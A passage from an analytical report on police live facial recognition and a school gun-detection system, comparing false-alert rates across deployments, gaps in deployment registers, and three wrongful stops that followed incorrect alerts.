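In October 2025, the Metropolitan Police published its first annual report on live facial recognition, covering the year to September 2025. Officers made 962 arrests after deployments that year. The system scanned more than three million faces and wrongly matched ten people (Metropolitan Police, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025). *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) reports 203 deployments and 2,077 alerts.

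The force expressed its ten errors as 0.0003 per cent of the faces scanned, which is the chance that a passer-by sets off a false alert. An operator deciding whether to trust an alert needs the errors as a share of alerts, which is 0.48 per cent, or about one in 208.

False alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of the London total in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025, according to South East Londoner, a local news site. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly matched in the annual report were black. The police say that the imbalance is not statistically significant. It would be hard for any imbalance among ten people to be conclusive, so the lack of significance is not reassuring and there is reason to keep counting.

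For an operator, a match is correct if it identifies the right person, whatever the reason for the listing. Besides people wanted for arrest, the watchlist includes people such as registered sex offenders, and officers stop them to check that they are obeying court conditions. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest.

The Metropolitan Police had not published a successor to the 2025 report when Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* appeared, and the force's website still listed only the 2025 edition in mid-November 2026. The force does keep a register of deployments, which lists 248 from 6 January to 7 September 2026, lasting about 1,270 hours in total. The rows for those deployments add up to 2,435 alerts, 13 of which the force recorded as false.

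Western Australia's police ran a facial recognition trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports 209 alerts after three months, eight of them incorrect. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* gives a final total of 292 alerts from 1,380,882 faces, nine of them incorrect. One of the 83 alerts after the three-month count was therefore incorrect.

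The Australian police, like the London force, divided their errors by the number of faces, which gave 0.00065 per cent. As a share of alerts, the errors come to 3.1 per cent. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad* (2026) reports that Bill Rowlings, who runs the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia, proposed a third measure, the share of arrested people whom the courts do not convict. That would not measure how often alerts are wrong, because a court can acquit someone whom the software identified correctly, and a wrongly matched person whom officers let go never reaches court.

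The next table compares how often alerts arrived with how often they were wrong.

| Where and when | Alerts | Average frequency | Recorded as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, Cardiff, 2017 | 2,470 | 618 a day | 93% |
| London streets, January to September 2026 | 2,435 | 9.8 per deployment | 0.5% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 292 | 2.9 per deployment | 3.1% |
| Essex, October 2023 to February 2025 | 61 | 1.6 per deployment | 1.6% |
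| London railway stations, February to July 2026 | 1 | 1 in 18 deployments | 100% |

The Cardiff row uses police figures from ZDNet's *Facial recognition system had 7 percent hit rate*, which total slightly fewer alerts than the university evaluation counted. The Essex row comes from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025).

In these records, how often a system produced alerts did not indicate how accurate they were. Most alerts were wrong in both the busiest operation, Cardiff, and the quietest, at the stations, but for different reasons. Cardiff used poor photographs and an old algorithm, while hardly anyone on the stations' watchlist seems to have walked past. Essex had only 61 alerts, nearly all correct, and officers intervened after 57 of them.

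In the London register, 15 of the 248 deployments produced two alerts or fewer. Two of these produced none, and the other 13 produced 20 in total, all of which the force recorded as correct. All 13 false alerts came at deployments with six or more alerts. An operator who assumed that an alert at one of the quiet deployments was probably a mistake would have been wrong all 20 times. This does not show that quiet days are safer, because at one error in 187 alerts, only about a tenth of an error would be expected among 20.

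On these figures, an over-eager operator could also do only limited harm in London. If all of the 2026 alerts had come after lulls, and the lulls had raised acceptance of wrong alerts from 50 to 80 per cent, officers would have stopped about four more strangers in eight months. If the lulls had instead lowered acceptance of correct alerts from 90 to 80 per cent, about 240 more listed people would have walked past. The second number is much larger because nearly every alert is correct, which gives operators far more chances to dismiss a true match than to accept a false one. Neither change is known to have happened, and some may think a wrong stop far worse than a missed match.

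That argument depends on the software and the watchlist staying as good as they are now. If a force lowered its threshold, or used the system at a station where few wanted people pass, its figures would again be close to the top row of the worked example.

### What is missing from the records

To find out whether a lull changes decisions, a researcher needs the time since the previous alert, the time the operator took to decide, and a record of the alerts the operator rejected. The London register records the length of each deployment but not the time of each alert. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) gives start and finish times. It shows that operators at Manchester Airport watched from 07:55 to 13:55 on 15 January 2026 without an alert. The day before, they had two alerts in just over six hours, but the register does not give the time of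 either.

Rejected alerts are the hardest to trace. The London register has a column for alerts that an operator judges false without anyone checking the person, and it contains only zeros across all 248 deployments. Either operators rejected no alerts on their own judgement in eight months, or the force records those alerts somewhere else. The register also leaves six alerts, from three deployments, unclassified.

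The annual report for 2025 supports the idea that operators reject some alerts. The system wrongly matched ten people. Officers did not stop four of them, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. If operators rejected all four of those alerts, they accepted 60 per cent of the wrong ones, but officers may have tried to stop some of the four and lost them.

In Western Australia, all nine incorrect alerts led officers to speak to the person, and none led to an arrest or a complaint, according to the police commissioner, Col Blanch. Yet Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reports that the force's rules require officers to verify each alert by eye before acting. Taken literally, Blanch's statement means that this check stopped no wrong matches. But the force may count an alert as incorrect only after officers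 have spoken to the person. In that case, every incorrect alert would involve a conversation by definition, and operators may have rejected any number of other wrong matches that were not counted.

The single alert at the railway stations is the closest recent parallel to the ten-hour day at Stratford in 2018. Police spent nearly 100 hours on the trial, so whoever judged that alert had probably seen very few others, if any. Biometric Update does not report how long the shift had lasted when the alert came, or whether anyone approached the matched person. Three more columns in a register would have made the alert usable as evidence.

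Even with complete records, the force in London would need more than eight years to collect enough wrong alerts to answer the question. The experiment proposed earlier needs about 160, half of them after long waits and half after short ones, and this estimate assumes a rate of 13 in eight months.

Fixed cameras could make the records more useful, or at least more uniform, because decisions are easier to log at a desk than in a van. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes a pilot in Croydon in which police mounted cameras on street furniture and watched the pictures remotely instead of from a van. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the system scanned 470,000 faces and raised one false alert. But operators working remotely can't take a second look at the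 person directly.

### Three stops after wrong alerts

Aggregate figures show little about how a wrong alert leads to a stop or how long the mistake lasts. The alert that led officers to surround a schoolboy in Romford in 2019 came soon after the previous one, so a long quiet period can't explain that stop. The officers on the street had acted on the alert on their own devices before the operators in the van rejected the match.

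The system confused Shaun Thompson with his brother, and the stop that followed lasted 30 minutes, according to South East Londoner. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment*, Thompson says that he cooperated with the officers but that his bank cards and passport did not convince them the software was wrong.

If his account is right, the identity check did not work as the police say it should. Officers weighed the computer's match against a passport, when they were supposed to use the passport to test the match. Automation bias can therefore affect the people whose job is to correct the operator's decision, as well as the operator.

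The High Court dismissed Thompson's case in April 2026, finding that the force's policy contained "adequate and lawful constraints", and Thompson said he would appeal, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. The police had separately paid him a settlement for damages, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*. After the legal action began, the force narrowed its rules on who may go on a watchlist. None of these accounts gives the time of the previous alert, so they don't show whether Thompson's alert followed a quiet period.

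The third case involved Omnilert's software, which schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use to search camera images for guns rather than faces. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School, where he was holding a crumpled bag of Doritos. Officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him.

Human reviewers saw the alert at two stages and reached different answers. Omnilert said that the image closely resembled a firearm and that it had verified the image and forwarded it, according to Particle.news' *Bodycam Shows Teen Handcuffed After AI Flags Doritos Bag as Gun*. The school district's own safety staff then decided that there was no threat. Particle.news' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos* gives the times from district records:

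| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software flags a possible gun |
| By 7:06 | District safety staff cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal, who has not seen the cancellation, reports the alert |
| About 7:23 | Police arrive |

The second reviewers took at most two minutes and correctly rejected the alert, but their rejection made no difference because the original alert had already reached someone who could act on it and the cancellation had not. A rejection protects a person only if it reaches everyone who received the alert. The same problem arose in Romford, but this case involved guns.

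The district announced annual retraining and clearer instructions for alerts after school hours. In a joint statement, Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district and the police promised to ensure that staff understood and followed the existing procedures. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and rejected the family's claim that the software had discriminated by race. The timeline starts with the alert, so it doesn't show how long anyone had waited for one. A long wait could hardly explain the outcome anyway, because the staff who reviewed the picture for the district judged it correctly.

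### Arrests after database searches

Some of the best-known mistakes with facial recognition differ from these cases because they arose when police searched a database with a picture of an unknown suspect, looked through the candidates the software returned, and decided to investigate one of them. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft committed more than a year earlier, after software had matched a picture from the shop's camera with an old driving licence photograph of his.

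The London force uses the same method, which it calls retrospective facial recognition, and has a person review each result. An investigator chooses when to run the search, doesn't risk losing sight of a suspect while deciding, and can look for other evidence before anyone makes an arrest. When the investigator still accepts a wrong candidate, that is evidence of how far people trust a computer's match when they have plenty of time, but not of how hours of waiting affect a decision that an operator has to make in seconds.
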